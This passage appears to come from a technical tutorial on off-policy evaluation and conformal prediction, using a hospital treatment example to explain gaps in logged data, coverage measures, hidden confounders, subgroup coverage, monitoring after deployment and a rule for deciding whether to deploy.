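Where zero falls in the reward range also affects which policy an algorithm learns. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a case where rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time and each earns −1, weighting leaves out their −0.6 contribution and estimates both policies at −0.1, however large the log is. In their experiments, shifting all rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 badly hurt learning from weighted returns, although the shift doesn't change which policy is best.

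Rare actions also tend to make the estimate too low, as happened with the 500 ten-step trajectories. When safety is critical, Hanna and colleagues prefer a lower bound that is too low to one that is too high.

Other estimators lack this protection. Self-normalised weighting gives a success rate of 100%, because it divides by the sum of the weights, which is 950. That is the rate among patients whom the log covers, and the method assumes the same rate for the rest. A doubly robust estimate uses its model's predictions for the patients whom the log doesn't cover. If the model predicts success for everyone, every record contributes 1 and the lower limit is 99.1%, which is above the true success rate.

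### Checking the average weight

The average of the weights can reveal that actions are missing from the log. Its expected value is 1 if the log covers everything the policy might do. Otherwise, as Sachdeva and colleagues prove, the expected value falls below 1 by the probability that the policy takes an unlogged action. In the kidney example, the weights average 0.95, and 5% of the policy's actions are missing.

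A shortfall of 0.05 is easy to detect here because the weights barely vary. Their average has a standard error of 0.007, so 0.95 is about seven standard errors below 1. If the hospital had instead left out its kidney patients when it tested "new drug for everyone" with the weighted coin, the weights would be 0 or 2.5. The standard error would then be 0.038, and a shortfall of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. With ten fair-coin decisions per patient, the standard error would still be 0.11 after 88,000 patients.

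Sachdeva and colleagues give a formula for how much data this check needs. To estimate the missing share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 115,000 records if the smallest non-zero probability in the log is 0.4, and 184 million if it is 0.01.

For a single decision, the hospital can avoid most of this noise if it recorded the probability of every available treatment, not only the one it gave. It can then count the patients for whom the new policy would choose a treatment that the hospital had zero probability of giving. There are 50 in 1,000, which gives an exact upper limit of 6.3% on the missing share. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, keeps such records for AI agents that choose between software tools. When a policy would use a tool never tried in the log, Li reports its value as "not identified"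 instead of dropping those cases or filling in a prediction.

Neither check can detect situations missing from the log. If the log contains no children, the weights still average 1, because the average covers only patients in the log. If deployment will include children, the population changes, and handling that change requires different methods.

### Empty cells and fitted functions

A method that counts records has a cell for "kidney disease, new drug" with a count of zero. The pessimistic calculation gives that cell the largest possible penalty, so the cell's value is zero and the policy's certificate cannot exceed about 95%. Anyone can trace this limit to the empty cell in the table of counts.

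A fitted function has no cells, and it can carry a prediction across the gap, as the straight line did for the untested dose. Suppose the hospital models the success rate as a baseline, plus an effect of the drug, plus an effect of kidney disease. It has data on three of the four combinations: about 475 other patients on each drug and 50 kidney patients on the usual drug. All of them did well. The model predicts the fourth combination from these three:

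100% (others, new drug) + 100% (kidney, usual drug) − 100% (others, usual drug) = 100%

A Hoeffding-type margin for this prediction is 19 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The certificate would put the share of kidney patients who do well on the new drug at 81% or more, but the true share is zero.

The model assumes that the drug and the disease don't interact. *Beyond Update Counts* (2026) works out what can be concluded from the data without that assumption. The interaction is the outcome in the missing cell minus the outcome predicted from the other three, and it can take any value that keeps the missing outcome within its possible range. Here it can be anywhere from −100 to 0 percentage points, and more records from the other three cells would not narrow that range.

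Some methods for fitted functions reveal gaps in the data. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a set of candidate value functions and a set of candidate weights, and treats poor data coverage as a case of wrong weights. If the value functions include the true one, the interval stays valid and its length shows how wrong the weights are. In the kidney example, though, the additive model is also wrong.

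### Measures of data coverage

Several numbers summarise how well a log covers a policy, and they disagree about the kidney policy.

| Measure | Value for the kidney policy | Reveals the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrability (largest ratio) | Infinite | Yes |
| Average weight | 0.95 | Yes, if the weights vary little |
| Effective sample size | 950 of 1,000 | No |
| Feature coverage, additive model | 1.01, where 1 is best | No |
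| Chance of a poorly covered case | 5% | Yes |

Jiang and Xie compare how often a policy takes each action in each situation with how often that pair appears in the data. The largest of these ratios is usually called concentrability. Steier notes that when it is infinite for the optimal policy, no method can consistently improve on current practice without further assumptions.

Full coverage requires a finite ratio for every policy an algorithm might consider, and few logs meet that requirement. Partial coverage requires a finite ratio for only one policy of interest, such as the optimal policy in the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration. Evaluation can require even less because, as Steier points out, the log needs to cover only the policy being evaluated. A hospital may therefore be able to evaluate a modest proposal using a log that covers too little to find the best policy.

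The largest ratio can overstate how poorly a log covers a policy. Suppose a policy visits one pair 1% of the time, the data contain that pair 0.01% of the time, and the policy otherwise matches the data. The largest ratio is 100, but the average of the squared ratio over the data, another common measure, is only about 2 because the policy visits that pair so rarely. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average squared ratio. For "painkiller B for everyone", that average is 50, so 1,000 records give an effective sample size of 20, the number of patients who took B.

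But effective sample size measures only how unevenly the cases in the log are weighted. The kidney policy's missing cases have no records and therefore no weights. The remaining weights are nearly equal, so the effective sample size is 950, which looks excellent despite the missing cases.

Feature coverage measures how well the log covers the features used by a linear model, rather than each situation and action separately. If φ is the average feature list under the new policy and Σ is the average of each logged feature list multiplied by itself, the measure is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. It is small when the policy's average features are a combination of features that are well represented in the log. In the additive model, the feature list for "kidney disease, new drug" is a combination of the lists for the other three pairs, so coverage is 1.01, almost as good as if the new policy had collected the data. If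 the hospital adds a feature for the interaction, no record contains that feature, Σ has no inverse, and the measure becomes infinite. Feature coverage therefore reveals the gap only if the chosen model can represent it.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend this measure to sequences of decisions. They find the matrix that best predicts the next step's average features from the current ones, use it to carry the starting features forward in time, and measure how well the log covers the discounted total. With this "feature-dynamics coverage" C, a standard linear method has an error of at most about

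(V / (1 − γ)) · √( C · ln(1/δ) / n )

for large n, where V is the largest possible return. If every pair has its own feature, C becomes the average squared ratio. An older alternative, based on how close a certain matrix is to having no inverse, changes when someone merely rescales the features, for instance by recording doses in grams instead of milligrams. The new measure does not.

Amortila and colleagues also give a version of C that a user can compute from the log. It replaces ln(1/δ) with d + ln(1/δ), where d is the number of features, and it is infinite if the estimated matrix has no inverse. This version is more practical, but the bound has an unspecified constant and so does not give a numerical certificate. Both versions also assume that the true value function is linear in the features, which a user cannot confirm from the log for unlogged actions.

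The chance of a poorly covered case comes from Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*. Suwandi studies agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and bounds the error in a policy's predicted value by

P(c) + √( (ln 2 / 2) · c · η )

for returns between 0 and 1. P(c) is the probability that an episode enters a branch where the policy's ratio to the data exceeds c, and η is the model's average prediction error on the kind of data it learned from, in bits per episode. An infinite ratio no longer makes the bound infinite if the policy seldom reaches the uncovered branch. With P(c) = 5%, c = 10 and η = 0.001, the error is at most about 11 percentage points. Suwandi also proves that neither term can be dropped. In an example with the same structure as the kidney policy, the model makes no errors at all on the logged data, and the predicted value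 is wrong by exactly the probability of the unlogged action.

Planning makes a model's errors on rarely seen actions more dangerous. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices, and every sequence of choices has an expected reward of 0.5 except one, which has 0.25. The model wrongly predicts 0.75 for that sequence. If the agent makes ten choices by coin flip, the sequence occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes, so the model's average error is under a thousandth of a bit. A planner using this model picks that sequence because it has the highest predicted reward.

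The hospital can estimate most of these measures well for a single decision with known probabilities, but not in general for many decisions. Suwandi does not claim that one can determine P(c) from an arbitrary finite dataset.

### What no method can recover

None of these measures can establish that unseen cases are safe, because worlds that differ only in unlogged outcomes produce the same records, as *Beyond Update Counts* shows. Suppose the new drug harms every kidney patient in one world and none in another. No kidney patient in the hospital's log takes the drug, so each possible log is as likely in one world as in the other. Any method will therefore put its upper limit on harm below the missing share of 5% equally often in both. Such a limit is false in the harmful world, so a method with δ = 0.05 can produce one at most 5% of the time in either world. A valid upper limit on harm must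 almost always be at least as large as the missing share, whatever inequality or model the hospital uses.

The honest answer is then a range. Its width, before any allowance for sampling error, is the missing share multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. Li derives the corresponding width for the difference between two policies:

(highest outcome − lowest outcome) × average over situations of Σ (unlogged actions a) |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)|

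where π₀ is the policy for comparison. If both policies take the same unlogged action, its unknown effect cancels. A hospital can therefore sometimes establish that one policy is better than another without being able to establish the value of either.

Only an assumption can make the range narrower. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) assumes a limit on how quickly outcomes change between similar cases. Suppose the trial had excluded only patients with a kidney score below 30, and 2% of those at 30 had complications. If the complication rate rises by at most one percentage point for each point the score falls, it is at most 12% at a score of 20. The method uses fitted outcomes where data are adequate and this kind of limit where they are sparse or missing. But the assumed maximum increase cannot be confirmed from the records, and the range is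 wrong if the drug becomes toxic just below 30.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, warn against confusing regions that have no data with regions that have little. Clipping large weights can steady an estimate when an action is rare in the log, but it cannot replace missing records. Treating a rare action as absent wastes information and gives an unnecessarily wide range. It is often impossible to tell from the log alone whether an action was rare or never used in practice. If doctors gave the new drug to 1% of kidney patients, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 such patients received it, so the hospital needs the recorded probabilities of each treatment.

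The trajectories of the two policies can still overlap when there is a gap at a single step. The kidney policy has a gap, yet 95% of its cases match the log. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of such a gap when they say it leaves no overlap at all.

*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) derives a lower bound on estimation error from sets of actions that may be missing from the log. Suppose a policy takes some action for 5% of patients, but each patient in the log had only a 0.1% chance of receiving it. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 records contain no example of the action. Those records can't show whether it always causes complications or never does, although the policy's complication rate would be five percentage points higher in the first case. Every estimator therefore has a root-mean-square error of at least 1.5 percentage points in at least one of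 the two cases. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, show that for single decisions, without a reliable model of rewards, importance weighting and doubly robust estimates are already within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case error, so a better general-purpose estimator would help the hospital little.

Chen and colleagues cite two proofs that, when coverage is insufficient, the number of records any algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, suppose harm follows only one particular sequence of twenty two-way choices, and the hospital made each logged choice by coin flip. It would need records from about 3.1 million patients for a 95% chance of seeing that sequence at least once.

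### Estimated probabilities and hidden confounders

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows the probability of each logged treatment. Often it has to estimate those probabilities, and the errors multiply over several decisions. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) analyses a log with two equally likely actions at each step. If the estimated probability of the new policy's action is 0.45 instead of 0.5 at each of ten steps, every relevant weight is 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.87, times its correct size. If the estimate is 0.55, the weights shrink to 39% of their correct size, and a true complication rate of 10% is estimated at 3.9%.

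Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimating the probabilities from the same records often gives more accurate values than using the true ones. Like self-normalised weighting, this corrects for a chance imbalance between the two drugs. But accuracy on average is not a guarantee. Chandak and colleagues say that without the true probabilities, their method can give only estimates and approximate bootstrap bounds.

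A more serious problem arises when the doctors acted on something that nobody recorded. An unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome is called a hidden confounder, and it can make estimates from the log wrong even when the log covers every treatment thoroughly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the absence of hidden confounders as a requirement for off-policy evaluation, separate from the requirement that the log include the new policy's actions.

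Suppose half of a hospital's 1,000 patients are frail. Doctors notice this but do not record it, and they give a new drug to 20% of frail patients and 80% of the others. The drug causes complications in 26% of frail patients and 2% of the others, so giving it to everyone would harm 14%. In the records, 500 patients took the drug and 34 of them (6.8%) had complications, which gives an exact upper limit of 9.0%. If the hospital's risk limit is 10%, it would decide to give the drug to everyone, even though the true risk is above that limit. The records have no empty cell, and each patient appears to have had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so the weights average exactly 1.

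Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounders with a limit on how strong they can be. The hospital might assume that, whatever the doctors noticed, no patient's chance of getting the new drug was below 20% or above 80%. The correct weight for a patient on the drug is then between 1.25 and 5, instead of exactly 2. The 34 recorded complications stand for between 34 × 1.25 and 34 × 5 complications per 1,000 patients, so the complication rate for everyone is between 4.3% and 17%. This range contains the true 14%. Allowing for sampling error raises the upper limit to about 22.5%.

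The data cannot show whether 20% and 80% are the right limits, but the hospital can calculate how much hidden steering there could be before its decision would change. The upper limit stays below 10% only if no patient's true chance of getting the drug was less than 45%. Anyone who knows how the doctors worked can judge whether that is plausible, and here it clearly isn't. In a treatment with ten decisions, the same small allowance would multiply the upper limit by up to 2.87, so allowing for even slight hidden steering over a long treatment can make the range too wide to be useful.

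The hospital can create the same problem by simplifying its data. Suppose it knew the 20% and 80% probabilities but released records that merged frail patients with the others. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that outside analysts can determine a policy's value only if all the patient histories merged into one record have the same weight for each action. For the new drug the weights are 5 and 1.25, so analysts could not determine the policy's value from the merged records. The coarsest release that works groups patients by their weights, so a hospital could publish the weights in place of the medical details behind them.

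Randomising treatment would remove this bias but would not fill gaps in the data. The trial in the kidney example assigned treatment exactly as described, and its data still had a gap.

### Keeping to well-covered actions

The strongest reply is that nobody has to deploy a policy that the log doesn't cover. If the hospital keeps kidney patients on the usual drug, the missing share is zero and the weighted certificate is valid again.

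Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways of handling unlogged actions on image-classification and credit-card data. The first forbids them. The second allows them but fills in their rewards with either the worst possible value or a model's prediction. The third, policy restriction, caps the total probability that a policy may give them and uses the average weight to enforce the cap.

Forbidding unlogged actions worked poorly, probably because it often removed the best action, and it gained the least from additional data. It also requires the old policy's probabilities for every new case, which takes a lot of computation if the system has gone through many versions. Filling in predicted rewards worked well when the reward model was good, but much worse when some of the inputs were withheld from the model. Restricting the policy worked well throughout and doesn't need a reward model.

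A cap on the share of a policy's actions that are unlogged also limits how wrong a certificate can be. With a cap of 1%, those actions can add at most one percentage point to the complication rate. The hospital could give the new drug to one in five kidney patients and stay within that cap. But the cap limits only the average complication rate, and every kidney patient who got the drug would have complications.

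Li's experiments measured how much full restriction reduced performance. The agents earned a point for each completed task, minus fees and a penalty for unsafe actions. When the log included every tool, the best learned policy scored 0.51 per task. When the log left out three tools, the best learned policy restricted to the remaining tools scored 0.36. Hand-written rules that used the missing tools scored 0.50 in both cases. The rules were much better than the restricted policy, but the restricted log was not enough to establish that, because the rules' value could not be identified from it.

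Making the methods more cautious did not make them safer in those experiments. In the setting with every tool, Li also tried versions that abstained unless the log held at least five similar choices and the predicted value was high enough. The share of tasks with an unsafe action rose from 0.50% to 0.62% for one method and from 0.81% to 0.88% for the other, while both completed far fewer tasks. Most categories had too few records to support an action, and the test did not detect out-of-date approvals, which caused some of the unsafe actions.

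When an acceptable policy is already in use, copying it where data are missing is often better than abstaining. In a test on public function-calling tasks, Li compared new policies with a simple text-matching policy that sometimes chose unlogged functions. When abstention replaced the new policy's unlogged choices, the range of possible differences between the policies was 0.21 wide, on a scale where single outcomes run from −1 to 1. Copying the text-matching policy wherever the two differed and the log lacked one of their choices reduced that width to zero in all five runs, because the unknown outcomes cancelled. Sampling error remained, with only 57 to 132 test tasks per run. None of the 15 runs on these tasks certified an improvement. Copying also preserves any risks in the existing policy.

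Data from elsewhere can fill a gap without the hospital having to try the missing action on its own patients. Chandak and colleagues note that when records come from several behaviour policies, those policies only need to cover the new policy's actions between them. If another hospital has given the drug to kidney patients with known probabilities, combining the two logs makes it possible to estimate the proposed policy's value, provided the drug affects both hospitals' patients in the same way. Without such records, restricting the policy to actions already in the log makes the gap permanent, because a hospital that never gives kidney patients the new drug never collects data on how it affects them.

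## Subgroups and changed populations

A conformal guarantee can fail to hold for a group of patients even when the data include them. Suppose a hospital's model predicts blood sugar a few hours ahead. Its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units for adults and 30 for children, who make up 5% of patients. Split conformal prediction, with the absolute error as its score, gives every patient an interval that extends the same distance above and below the prediction. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, that distance is 17.7 units. Of every 1,000 patients, about 100 have a true value outside their interval, as intended, but 28 of those 100 are among the 50 children. The intervals cover 92% of adults and 45% of children.

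More calibration data would not help, because the limit would still be about 17.7, only with less variation. A stricter threshold with a calibration-conditional guarantee helps little, because that guarantee still applies to the average over all patients.

### Coverage for groups named in advance

The hospital wants 90% coverage for each patient, given everything it has recorded about that patient. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes this as one of three competing goals, along with assuming nothing about how the data arise and being valid for a finite sample. Proofs by Vovk, by Lei and Wasserman, and by Barber and colleagues show that no useful method can achieve all three.

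If inputs such as weight are continuous, no calibration patient exactly matches the new one. A second population could be identical to the first except that the one in a million patients most like the new patient have outcomes far outside the interval. A calibration set of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of including none of them, so the hospital would almost always compute the same interval for both populations. A method that covered the new patient's outcome 90% of the time in every such population would have to give that patient an infinitely wide interval at least 90% of the time.

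The simplest way to achieve coverage for a few large groups is to calibrate each one separately, which gives error limits of about 16 units for adults and 49 for children. Each group then needs enough cases of its own. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a hospital needs 29 children and would have to record about 580 patients to find them.

Separate calibration does not work directly when groups overlap, as children and kidney patients do. Gibbs and colleagues handle overlapping groups by letting the threshold vary with the patient's characteristics. They start from this condition:

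average of f(x) · (c − (1 − α)) = 0

Here c is 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, and f is any function of the patient's recorded characteristics x. If the condition holds for every possible f, coverage is exactly 1 − α for every kind of patient, which is the impossible goal. If it holds only for the constant f = 1, coverage is 1 − α on average over all patients. The method lets the user choose a class of functions between these two extremes. If the class contains one function per group, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, coverage is 1 − α within every group.

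The method finds the threshold by fitting a quantile regression to the calibration scores, using the chosen functions as inputs. It includes the new patient in the fit, trying each possible score for that patient in turn. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, an earlier method that left the new patient out could fall well short of its target even with large samples.

A randomised version gives exactly 1 − α in every group. Without randomisation, coverage in a group is at least 1 − α and at most

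1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · share of patients in the group)

With 1,000 calibration patients and two groups, coverage for the children is between 90% and 94%. With 20 groups, the upper limit exceeds 100%. The children would still have at least 90% coverage, but the formula would not rule out intervals that are far too wide.

These guarantees still average over calibration sets, so a hospital that calibrates once, on 50 children, can be 95% confident only that coverage for children is at least 82.6%. It must also choose the groups before looking at the results, because a search for badly covered groups will find some by chance.

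A better score can make coverage more equal across groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction. If the hospital divided each error by the spread of errors it expects for that patient, and those estimates were right, a single threshold would cover adults and children equally.

### Detecting uneven coverage

A hospital that suspects a high miss rate in a particular group can check by counting the misses in that group. If 27 of 50 children in a separate audit fall outside their intervals, the miss rate for children is above 40% with 95% confidence, by the exact binomial bound. It is harder to find a problem that nobody has thought to check for.

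Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, carry out the search by training a classifier to predict, from a case's inputs, whether its prediction set will contain the true answer. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance. They test the classifier on cases it was not trained on and use its advantage over that constant prediction to estimate how far, on average over cases, coverage is from 90%.

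They compared this diagnostic with existing ones on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected how unpredictable the outcome was. Ordinary conformal sets had uneven coverage, with a true average deviation of 9.8 percentage points. A second collection, built from the true distribution, had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. The table shows the results with 1,500 test cases.

| Diagnostic | Uneven coverage | Even coverage |
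|---|---|---|
| Average gap across clusters of similar cases | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the data | 74% | 79% |
| Classifier-based estimate of the average deviation | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The cluster method, one of the most widely used, barely distinguished the two situations, even with 5,000 test cases. The worst-slice method raised a false alarm when coverage was even, because some of the many slices it searches look bad by chance. It still performed poorly with 50,000 cases.

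On eight real datasets, the classifier-based estimates of unevenness were also much larger than those from clustering. The true amount is unknown, but apart from sampling error, a weaker classifier underestimates it, so a larger estimate is usually closer. An estimate near zero may therefore only mean that the classifier was poor.

An average deviation can also make a serious problem look small. In the blood-sugar example, the average is only 4.5 points, although coverage for children is 45 points too low. Half of the 4.5 comes from adults, whose coverage is slightly too high. Braun and colleagues can report shortfalls and excesses separately, which would give an average shortfall of 2.3 points, but a hospital would still need to check children's coverage directly to see how low it is.

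### Reweighting for a changed population

Uneven coverage becomes a larger problem when the mix of patients changes. If the hospital lends its model to another hospital where half the patients are children, the 17.7-unit limit covers only 68.5% of patients, even though the model still works just as well for each kind of patient. Kotte's and Balaji's thresholds for language models also usually failed on harder datasets, although in those cases the tasks themselves had changed.

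Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a change in the mix. It has four steps.

1. Give each calibration case a weight, which is how much more common its inputs are in the new population than in the old one. Here children go from 5% to 50% of patients, so each child has a weight of 10. Each adult has a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53.
2. Give the new patient a weight in the same way, and an infinite score.
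3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up the weights, and stop when the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

If all weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. With correct weights, coverage in the new population is at least 1 − α on average. The table compares three choices of error limit, assuming large calibration sets.

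| Error limit | Adults covered | Children covered | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7 for everyone | 92% | 45% | 90% | 68.5% |
| 38.5 for everyone, from weighting | over 99.9% | 80% | 99% | 90% |
| 16.4 for adults, 49.3 for children | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Weighting restores the average coverage at the new hospital, but children there still have only 80% coverage. Separate limits work at both hospitals without any weights, because if each group has 90% coverage, so does any mixture of the groups. Gibbs and colleagues extend this reasoning beyond groups. Each non-negative function f in their chosen class describes a possible change in the mix of patients. Their method guarantees 90% coverage under all of those changes at once, unless the class is very flexible, in which case it can only estimate the coverage under each change.

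Large weights make the result depend on a few cases. With 50 children among 1,000 calibration patients, the effective sample size is about 190. If there are only 20 calibration patients and one is a child, that child has nearly half the total weight when the new patient is an adult. The sum of the weights cannot reach 90% without including the child, so the threshold is at least as large as that one child's error. When the new patient is also a child, the infinite score has a third of the total weight, and the interval is infinite. At a 90% target, this happens whenever the new patient's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration cases' total. An infinite interval at least shows that the calibration set has too few similar patients.

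The weights usually have to be estimated, for example by training a classifier to distinguish patients at the two hospitals. This requires the new patients' characteristics but not their outcomes. Lei and Candès showed in 2021 that errors in the weights reduce coverage by at most

½ · average of |estimated weight − true weight|

where the average is over the original population. If the hospital assumed that 30% of the new patients were children when 50% were, this formula would allow coverage to fall from 90% to 70%. In the blood-sugar example, actual coverage would be about 84%. But a hospital cannot compute the loss from its data alone, because the formula contains the true weights.

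Weighting also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals. If the new hospital measures blood sugar with a different device, correct weights for age will not fix the intervals.

### Intervals for outcomes under a new policy

A new treatment policy changes outcomes even if the patients stay the same. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) adapts weighted conformal prediction to handle this change when each case involves a single decision. The method gives an interval for one patient's outcome under the new policy, whereas off-policy evaluation bounds the average outcome.

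The weight now depends on the outcome as well as the patient. Suppose that, for patients of a certain kind, 40% recover within a week on drug A and 80% on drug B. If doctors chose between the drugs by a fair coin flip, 60% of these patients in the log recovered, while 80% would recover under a policy that always gives B. A logged recovery therefore has a weight of 80/60, or 1.33, and a logged failure to recover has a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. The new patient's outcome is unknown, so the method tries each possible outcome, computes a threshold using that outcome's weight, and keeps the outcome if its score does not exceed the threshold.

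To find these weights, the hospital needs a model of how each drug affects outcomes. The coverage loss is again at most half the average error in the weights. Taufiq and colleagues argue that errors in the outcome model affect these intervals less than intervals taken directly from the model, because here the model affects only the weights. The guarantee holds on average over datasets and requires that doctors did not act on unrecorded information.

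In *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022), Zhang, Shi and Luo avoid the outcome model by selecting logged cases whose action matches one drawn from a specially designed policy. Their method works only for a limited number of distinct actions, so it would not suit a continuous dose. It also requires the behaviour policy to have had some minimum probability of choosing each action for every patient.

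*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) handles continuous doses and gives a guarantee for the dataset actually drawn. Its method discards records at random so that the remaining ones look as if the new policy had produced them. Suppose 40% of patients in the log received the new drug and the proposed policy would give it to 70%. The importance weights are 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, for the new drug and 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, for the usual one. The method keeps each record with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, so it keeps every record of the new drug and about 29% of the others, or roughly 571 of 1,000 records.

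It fits a model to some of these records and calibrates it on the rest, using the stricter binomial threshold. This gives a calibration-conditional guarantee if the behaviour policy is known.

The drawback is that the method discards data. On average, it keeps n divided by the largest weight. That weight is 50 for "painkiller B for everyone", so the method would keep about 20 of 1,000 records, too few for a finite interval with 90% coverage and 95% confidence.

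If the behaviour policy has to be estimated, coverage can fall by up to the average error in the weights. Wan and colleagues bound this loss for the case where the true behaviour policy is one of a finite list of candidates. With 100 candidates, weights of at most 2, and 1,000 records used to choose among the candidates, coverage of an 80% interval could be as low as 31% under the bound, even before allowing for the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 such records, the figure is 75%. The hospital can compute the bound, but it has to assume that its list contains the true policy.

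They compared their method with that of Taufiq and colleagues in 1,000 simulations, each with 2,000 records, a continuous dose and a target of 80% coverage. They deliberately gave the older method a wrong outcome model, a single bell curve where the truth was a mixture of two, and its coverage generally fell below 80%. The new method reached 80% in most runs, and its intervals grew only moderately as δ went from 0.5 to 0.01. The test shows that a wrong outcome model can lower the older method's coverage, despite the model's indirect role, but it doesn't show how that method would perform with a good one.

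### Returns that the log never records in full

With an ongoing treatment, the log may end before the patient's full return is known. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, construct intervals for such returns. They add up the rewards from k recorded steps, then use a learned model to draw a random value for the rest of the return. They compare this total with the model's prediction to get a conformal score. To correct for the new policy, they resample short segments of the log according to their importance weights. A segment's weight is a product of only k ratios, so it grows much less than the weight of a whole trajectory.

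As the number of calibration segments grows, coverage is at least 1 − α minus two losses:

½ · average error in the weights + √( 2 · L · γᵏ · error in the return model )

Here γ is the discount factor and L is the highest value of the return's probability density. The model's error is the average distance its predicted returns would have to shift to match the true distribution, measured at the starting situation where that distance is largest. A larger k makes the guarantee depend less on the model but makes the weights harder to estimate. With γ = 0.8, L = 0.2 and a model error of 0.1, even with perfect weights, the guarantee for a 90% interval is 72% at k = 1 and 82% at k = 8.

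Measured coverage was much better. Gan and colleagues simulated a system with two states, using 400 trajectories of 30 steps each and a coverage target of 90%. The table shows their results for a new policy, averaged over 100 runs.

| Recorded steps used (k) | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

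The change of policy was mild. No step had an action ratio above 1.5, so even over an eight-step segment the ratios multiplied to at most about 26, compared with 256 for eight fair-coin decisions.

The method also combines intervals from many resamples, and a setting determines how many of them must contain a value for the final interval to include it. With k = 2, raising this setting from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered coverage from 96% to 91%. Gan and colleagues tuned it using long simulated trajectories that gave the true return almost exactly. A hospital with only a log of short trajectories could not do that, so it should not expect its intervals' coverage to be as close to the target.

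### Adjusting and monitoring after deployment

Once a system is in use, its operators can learn from its errors. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which changes the threshold after every case. It replaces the fixed error level α with a working level a, and updates it by

new a = old a + η · (α − m)

where m is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009 and makes the next set larger. Each success raises a by 0.001 and makes the next set slightly smaller. If a falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss.

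This last rule limits the total number of misses because each miss lowers the working level, which can never fall below −0.009. If the level starts at 0.10, the number of misses among the first T patients is at most 0.10 · T + 10.9, or 20 in the first 100 patients and 110 in the first 1,000. This limit requires no assumptions about the patients, the model or how either changes over time.

The method needs the true outcome of every case soon after the prediction. If a hospital treats ten patients a day and learns their outcomes after 30 days, about 300 patients will have received predictions before the first adjustment. The limit also applies only to the total number of misses, so the first 12 predictions could all be misses, or most of the misses could be children.

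Monitoring leaves the system unchanged and raises an alarm if it gets worse. The betting method for failure rates works here with the direction reversed. The bettor's money doubles after every miss and shrinks by a ninth after every success, and the hospital raises the alarm once the money reaches twenty times its starting amount. If the miss rate stays at or below 10%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

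At the new hospital, where the original limit misses 31.5% of patients, the monitor would raise the alarm after about 22 patients, seven of them misses. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 12% would take about 1,400 patients, even with the best stakes for that rate. At the original hospital, this monitor would probably never raise an alarm about the poor coverage for children, because the overall miss rate is exactly 10%. A separate monitor for children would raise one after about nine children, or 180 patients in total.

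Operators can also compare new patients' characteristics with those in the calibration set, which requires no outcomes. This could reveal the larger share of children on the first day, but not a new measuring device that makes the model's predictions wrong for patients who look the same as before. It might also raise an alarm over harmless changes.

Adaptive methods cannot justify the first decision to deploy, because their long-run guarantee holds for every model, including one that guesses at random. For a useless model, the method would alternate between prediction sets that include every answer and sets that miss the correct one. A hospital that knows only that the long-run miss rate will be near 10% therefore does not know whether its model is good. The method also depends on a safe fallback, such as sending a case to a doctor when the prediction set includes every answer. Giving a new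 drug to everyone has no such fallback, and adjusting a threshold later does not help patients the drug has already harmed.

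## From a certificate to a decision to deploy

The first decision to deploy has to rest on a certificate computed beforehand. The hospital needs a rule for acting on that certificate, including when the evidence is too weak to decide either way, and it must choose how much error to allow.

### Deploy, refuse or abstain

A three-way rule compares both limits on the risk with the risk limit α.

- If the upper limit is at most α, deploy.
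- If the lower limit is above α, refuse.
- Otherwise abstain, which means keeping the current system and collecting more data if possible.

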